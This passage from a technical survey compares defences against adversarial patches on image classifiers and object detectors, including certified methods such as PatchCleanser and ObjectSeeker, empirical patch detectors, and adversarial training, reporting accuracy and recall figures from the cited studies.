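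Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it. Xiang and colleagues found that when they assumed a patch four times its actual area, PatchCleanser's clean accuracy hardly changed, and its certified accuracy fell but stayed well above that of earlier defences. Certified accuracy on ImageNet also fell as patches grew, from 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels to 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112, a quarter of the picture.

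Strip voting is more flexible here because the vote doesn't depend on the patch's size. A defender can use the winning class's lead on an image to calculate the largest patch it would survive. With strips 25 pixels wide, a lead of 150 votes is enough for any patch up to 150/2 − 25 + 1 = 51 pixels wide. Levine and Feizi also found that the best strip width for CIFAR-10 didn't seem to depend on the patch's size, so one trained network can work for many sizes. The certificate must still include some limit because, as Xiang and colleagues point out in their work on certifying object detectors, nobody can certify a model against an attacker whose abilities are unknown or unbounded.

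A patch's shape matters as well as its area. A strip 2 pixels high that runs across the whole picture covers less than 1% of it, but a 64-pixel square mask cannot cover the strip. To handle every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the pixels, Xiang and colleagues combined masks for six shapes, from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5. With these masks, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square patch.

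Two stickers break the assumption of a single patch, since one mask may hide only one of them. The proof still works if the defender uses pairs of masks, but they then have to check every combination of up to four masks on the clean picture. With 36 masks, that is 66,711 combinations instead of 666. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. Strip voting with the settings above can't certify anything against two 42-pixel patches, since together they can touch 132 strips and the winner would again need a lead of 264.

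*Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that assumptions about a patch's size and placement often fail in practice. It gives the example of medical scans, where faults may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places. Because these faults are not attacks, a certificate against the worst possible patch may be the wrong tool for them.

The proofs also assume that every pixel outside the patch stays unchanged. This is true of a patch pasted into an image file, but a real sticker can cast a shadow or reflect light onto its surroundings, and a bright one can make the camera darken the rest of the photograph. These changes are probably small, but they affect the strips and masked copies that are assumed to be clean, and none of the certificates above covers them.

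## What protects object detectors from patches, and how much of it is proved?

PatchCleanser can protect a classifier because every mask that hides the patch should restore the same label. A detector outputs a list of boxes, which can change from one mask to another even when both hide the patch. For example, a mask may also hide a cyclist, and the list should then change. Two lists can also differ by one box out of thirty, or by a few pixels at the edge of one box. Researchers had to decide which of these differences matter before they could prove anything.

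Xiang and Mittal, and later Xiang and colleagues, give a guarantee for each object separately. An object is certified if no patch of a stated size can hide it, whatever the patch shows, so one picture can contain a certified car and an uncertified cyclist. Certified recall is the share of real objects in the test pictures that are certified.

Both groups report certified recall separately for patches over the object, near it and far from it. A patch over the object can cover the parts that identify it. An attacker who can't reach the object has to place the patch near it or far from it.

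### An alarm for unreported objects

Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard (2021) runs two networks. The first is an ordinary detector such as YOLOv4. The second resembles the one in PatchGuard, where each position on the internal grid takes input from only a small square of the picture, here 33 pixels wide. It outputs a map of where there seem to be objects of any kind.

The system then erases the marks inside each box from the ordinary detector. If a dense cluster of marks is left over, the detector has probably missed something, and the system raises an alarm. If the detector reports an object where the map is blank, the system accepts the detection. The second network misses many objects, and this rule keeps those misses from causing errors on clean pictures. With YOLOv4 on Pascal VOC, AP fell only from 92.9% to 92.4%, and the system raised a false alarm on 4.0% of clean pictures.

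To hide an object without setting off the alarm, a patch has to fool the detector and wipe the object's marks off the map. The proof assumes that the patch fools the detector. The patch can change only the map positions whose small square of the image it touches. Negative scores count as zero, so at worst the patch reduces the evidence at those positions to zero. The defender makes this worst-case change for every possible patch location. If a cluster of marks survives inside the object's box every time, the object is certified.

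Xiang and Mittal tested this with patches of 32 by 32 pixels in a 416 by 416 picture, about 0.6% of the area. To separate the map's errors from the detector's, they also simulated a detector that makes no mistakes on clean pictures. Even then, DetectorGuard certified only 28.6% of VOC objects against far patches, 20.7% against near ones and 8.3% against patches over the object, so the map is the bottleneck. The map works better for large objects such as dogs, for which certified recall was about 60% against near patches.

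### Hiding part of the picture

ObjectSeeker (2022), by Xiang and colleagues, needs only an ordinary detector. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it makes one copy of the picture with the first side covered and another with the second side covered. It then runs the detector on all 120 copies. If a patch lies entirely to the left of some vertical line, covering the left side removes it.

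Unlike PatchCleanser's masks, these lines don't depend on the patch's size, although the proof still does.

The same pedestrian may appear in dozens of the masked copies, sometimes with only half of the body in view, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicates. It also runs the detector on the unmasked picture, and drops a box from a masked copy if a box with the same label from the unmasked picture covers more than 60% of its area. It then merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and adds the results to the boxes from the unmasked picture.

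An attacker could try to exploit this step by making the detector report a false box that causes ObjectSeeker to drop the true one. Let G be the real object's box and M a box that the detector finds in a copy where the mask hides the whole patch. A false box can remove M only if it covers more than a share τ = 0.6 of it. Some of that overlap may lie outside the object, but no more than the part of M that does. The false box must therefore cover more than this share of the real object:

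$$\frac{\tau\,|M|-|M\setminus G|}{|G|}$$

If the object's box is 100 by 100 pixels and M covers exactly its left 60 columns, the formula gives 0.6 × 6,000 / 10,000, or 36%. If M also extends 20 columns past the box's edge, the formula gives (0.6 × 8,000 − 2,000) / 10,000, or 28%. If M survives, it covers at least that much of the object, and merging boxes can only increase the coverage. An object is certified if, for every patch position, some clean copy contains a box for which the formula gives a share above a threshold T.

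The table gives certified recall against a square patch covering 1% of the pixels, with T set to zero. Xiang and colleagues ran both defences on the same detector, YOLOR. They set its confidence threshold so that it found 80% of objects in unaltered images from VOC and 60% in those from COCO, a harder dataset.

| Data set | Defence | Far patch | Near patch | Patch over the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
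| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, any label | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, correct label | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, any label | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, correct label | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

ObjectSeeker is clearly stronger and loses little accuracy. The version that certifies labels lowered AP on VOC from 94.3% to 92.9%. But when the patch is over the object, the proof still fails for more than four objects in five. Nearly half of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, so it can hide many of them completely, and no defence could recover those. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, ObjectSeeker certified 82.3% of objects against patches far from the object but only 10.3% against patches over it.

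The method is also slow because it runs the detector 121 times per image. With 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, it took 0.77 seconds on one GPU. Using eight GPUs and smaller images cut this to 0.04 seconds, with almost no loss of certified recall.

Two patches are harder because ObjectSeeker then has to combine masks in pairs. Against two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall on 200 VOC images was 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for patches near it and 5.1% for patches over it. Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so the true figures may be lower but can't be higher.

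### What a certified object can still get wrong

With T at zero, an object counts as safe if the output contains a box that touches it at all, so a box around a pedestrian's shoe would be enough. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is sufficient for counting objects, but that a robot steering between large obstacles needs a higher threshold. Their certified recall on VOC, averaged over all thresholds, was 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for near ones and 4.35% for patches over the object.

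A box can also be far too big. One that covers the entire picture covers all of the pedestrian, so it meets the definition at every threshold, but a car can't use it to locate the pedestrian. DetectorGuard has the same weakness, because any box erases all the marks inside it. An attacker who makes the detector report one enormous box can prevent the alarm, and under the definition this is a success for the defence.

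Xiang and colleagues show that the definition is weak. A system that raises alarms could instead respond to every suspected attack by outputting an image-sized box for each class, and its certified recall would be the same, but the boxes would be useless whenever the alarm was false. They therefore also built a version of ObjectSeeker that certifies location, requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real box. It certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, but only against patches far from the object.

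Neither proof covers creation attacks. Xiang and Mittal suggest passing the contents of every reported box to a separate robust classifier and deleting the boxes it classifies as background. They present this as a strong defence but don't prove it. If the patch fills most of a false box, the classifier may keep the box, which they consider acceptable because a patch has no correct label. That may not be acceptable in driving, where a false stop sign could make a car brake.

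ObjectSeeker probably makes creation attacks easier. It keeps any sufficiently confident box from any masked copy unless the unmasked image already contains a similar one. Each line produces two masked copies, and at most one of them hides the whole patch. At least 60 masked copies therefore still show some of the patch, and each gives the attacker another chance to produce a false object. The cars that remember traffic signs have the same tradeoff, because memory makes it harder to hide a real sign from them but easier to make them register a false one.

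The certificates hold against patches with any pixel values, including colours no printer can make. This is a stronger guarantee than a defender needs against real stickers, so many uncertified objects may also be safe from them.

### Finding the patch and erasing it

Most defences for detectors have no proof. They typically look for the patch, blank it out or smooth it, and then run the detector as usual. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine such defences and the two certified ones on pictures of people. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, and pasted each type into photographs to get 94,000 images. The attacker had full access to the detector, but in the main test did not adapt the patch to the defence.

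The table gives the average AP for people under hiding attacks across all 11 detectors, and the lowest AP that any combination produced. Without a defence, the average was 30.7%.

| Defence | How it looks for the patch | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model: areas unlike clean images | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Large segmentation model: areas that don't fit the scene | 76.1% | 41.0% |
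| NAPGuard | Detector trained to find patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Areas with abrupt pixel changes | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Ad-YOLO | Detector trained to find patches | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | Segmentation model trained on patches | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually high entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong responses inside the network | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model: areas unlike clean images | 56.2% | 12.0% |

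The top three have nearly the same average, but PAD took about 30 seconds per picture and NutNet took 0.07 seconds. The last column matters more to a defender, because an attacker can choose the patch that works best.

Earlier papers often judged a defence by how accurately it located the patch. Zheng and colleagues found that this accuracy poorly predicts whether the detector recovers. NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. On one type of patch, the area NAPGuard marked had an IoU of 49% with the true patch, compared with 21% for PAD, yet the detector's AP was 68.2% with NAPGuard and 72.8% with PAD.

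One reason is that IoU gives two very different mistakes the same score. A defence that erases the whole patch and an equal area of background scores 50%, and so does one that erases exactly half of the patch and no background. The first removes the attack completely, while the second leaves half of the pattern in the image.

Erasing too much can still do harm. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of the patches and took 540 photographs of them from different distances and angles, in different light. Several defences that had done worse than PAD on the digital images did better on the photographs, because PAD sometimes mistook the people for patches and erased them.

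They also tested the two certified defences against one strong attack, T-SEA. On YOLOv3 with a single patch, AP was 32.2% without a defence, 68.5% with DetectorGuard, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. The test measures resistance to one known patch, while a certificate covers every patch in its threat model, so the higher AP doesn't make NutNet safer in general. AP also counts a person as detected only if the box matches with an IoU of at least 0.5. A box around someone's legs can satisfy ObjectSeeker's guarantee, but AP would count that person as missed.

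### Do natural-looking patches get past the defences?

Most of the defences had little effect against two kinds of patch, GNAP and DM-NAP, which are made with generative models and look like ordinary pictures. SAC changed AP by less than 0.2 points on either, and DIFFender lowered it by 6 points on GNAP. Zheng and colleagues describe these patches as the ones that bypass defences.

The natural-looking patches were also weak attacks in their results. Without any defence, AP was 73.5% under GNAP and 71.2% under DM-NAP, compared with 34% to 44% under three more conspicuous types. With each of the six defences in this comparison, the most damaging patch was still a conspicuous one. A natural look helps a patch escape people's notice, but on this evidence an attacker who only wants to evade the detector would do better with a conspicuous patch.

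Researchers had blamed high-frequency detail for defences missing natural-looking patches, because this detail was thought to resemble the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies and found little difference between natural-looking and conspicuous patches. They then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a trained network's features. The conspicuous patches resembled one another, but the natural-looking ones differed from them. A defence that has learned what typical adversarial patches look like will therefore miss a natural-looking one, such as a picture of a dog.

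Retraining gives some support to this explanation. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on part of their own collection, and AP rose by an average of 15.09 points across the three defenses and seven kinds of patch. On DM-NAP, NAPGuard rose from 71.4% to 85.7%. Two of the seven kinds were left out of the training data, and results on these varied widely. On one, AdvCloak, SAC rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, while Ad-YOLO rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%. Without SAC's gain on AdvCloak, the average gain over the other 20 results would be 12.5 points.

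### Attackers who know the defence

Several defences failed when Zheng and colleagues designed patches with knowledge of each one. SAC was easy to bypass. LGS looks for abrupt pixel changes, so an attacker can evade it just by adding a smoothness penalty when training the patch. Jedi and Zmask were more robust. Jedi looks for high entropy and Zmask for unusual responses inside the network, and a patch seems to need these properties, since lowering either one weakens the attack.

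PAD and DIFFender also resisted, but for less reassuring reasons. Zheng and colleagues say that PAD's large segmentation model makes gradient-based optimisation hard, and that DIFFender's randomness complicates the attacker's training. An attack can fail for these reasons even when a working patch exists. Rotations fooled networks easily once Engstrom and colleagues searched a grid instead of following gradients. An attacker can also average over a defence's randomness, as Ghiasi and colleagues did with noisy copies. A better attack may therefore defeat PAD and DIFFender.

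### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training teaches the detector itself to cope with attacked pictures, so the attacker has no separate patch-finder to evade. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues aimed to train one detector to resist both patches and adversarial textures, which cover most of a person's clothing.

Training on large patches seemed the obvious way to do this, but it failed. When they doubled the patch size, robustness dropped sharply against various attacks, perhaps because a large patch destroys too much of the object for the network to learn anything from it. Small patches alone gave little protection from textures. PBCAT therefore combines a strong change to a small area with a faint change to the whole picture:

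$$\delta=\mathrm{Apply}(\delta_p\odot M,\,x)+\delta_g$$

Here δ_p is a patch whose pixels may take almost any value, and M is a mask that keeps only part of it. The term δ_g is ordinary adversarial noise that covers the whole picture x and changes each value by at most 4/255.

During training, Li and colleagues place a square patch at a random position inside each object's box, because with a fixed position the detector could learn to find objects by looking for the patch. They divide the square into smaller tiles and attack only the half of the tiles with the largest average gradients. Earlier methods tried many positions for the patch, which would take far too long with several objects in every picture. Li and colleagues also use a single gradient calculation to update both the attack and the network, so their method takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

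Li and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on COCO and tested it on people wearing adversarial clothing patterns, with attacks adapted to the defence. AP was 60.2% against AdvTexture, a repeating pattern, and 56.4% against AdvCaT, which looks like camouflage. The AdvTexture result was 29.7 points better than that of the best earlier defence, which must have scored about 30%. The gain is large, particularly since they had not trained on textures, but none of it is proved.

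When a defender retrains a detector on adversarial patches, an attacker can make a new patch against the retrained detector. The defender can train on that patch too, and the attacker can then make another.

### When the attack covers the whole scene

ObjectSeeker's certified recall against patches near the object and patches far from it barely changed when the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the picture. But the proof applies only if a line can separate the whole attack from a recognisable part of the object, which would be impossible if an adversarial texture covered the whole scene.

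Every masked copy that showed a person would also show some of the texture, so none of the 120 copies would be clean. ObjectSeeker's certification procedure requires a mask that removes the whole attack, so it would certify nothing here. The detector might still find some of the people, but without any guarantee. Adversarial clothing causes a similar problem, because a mask that hides the whole outfit also hides most of the wearer.

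The unproved defences have no obvious way to stop this attack either. To erase the texture, a defence would have to blank out everything around the people, which requires locating them. PBCAT's training doesn't include such an attack, because its strong changes all lie inside the objects' boxes, and elsewhere it changes no value by more than 4/255.
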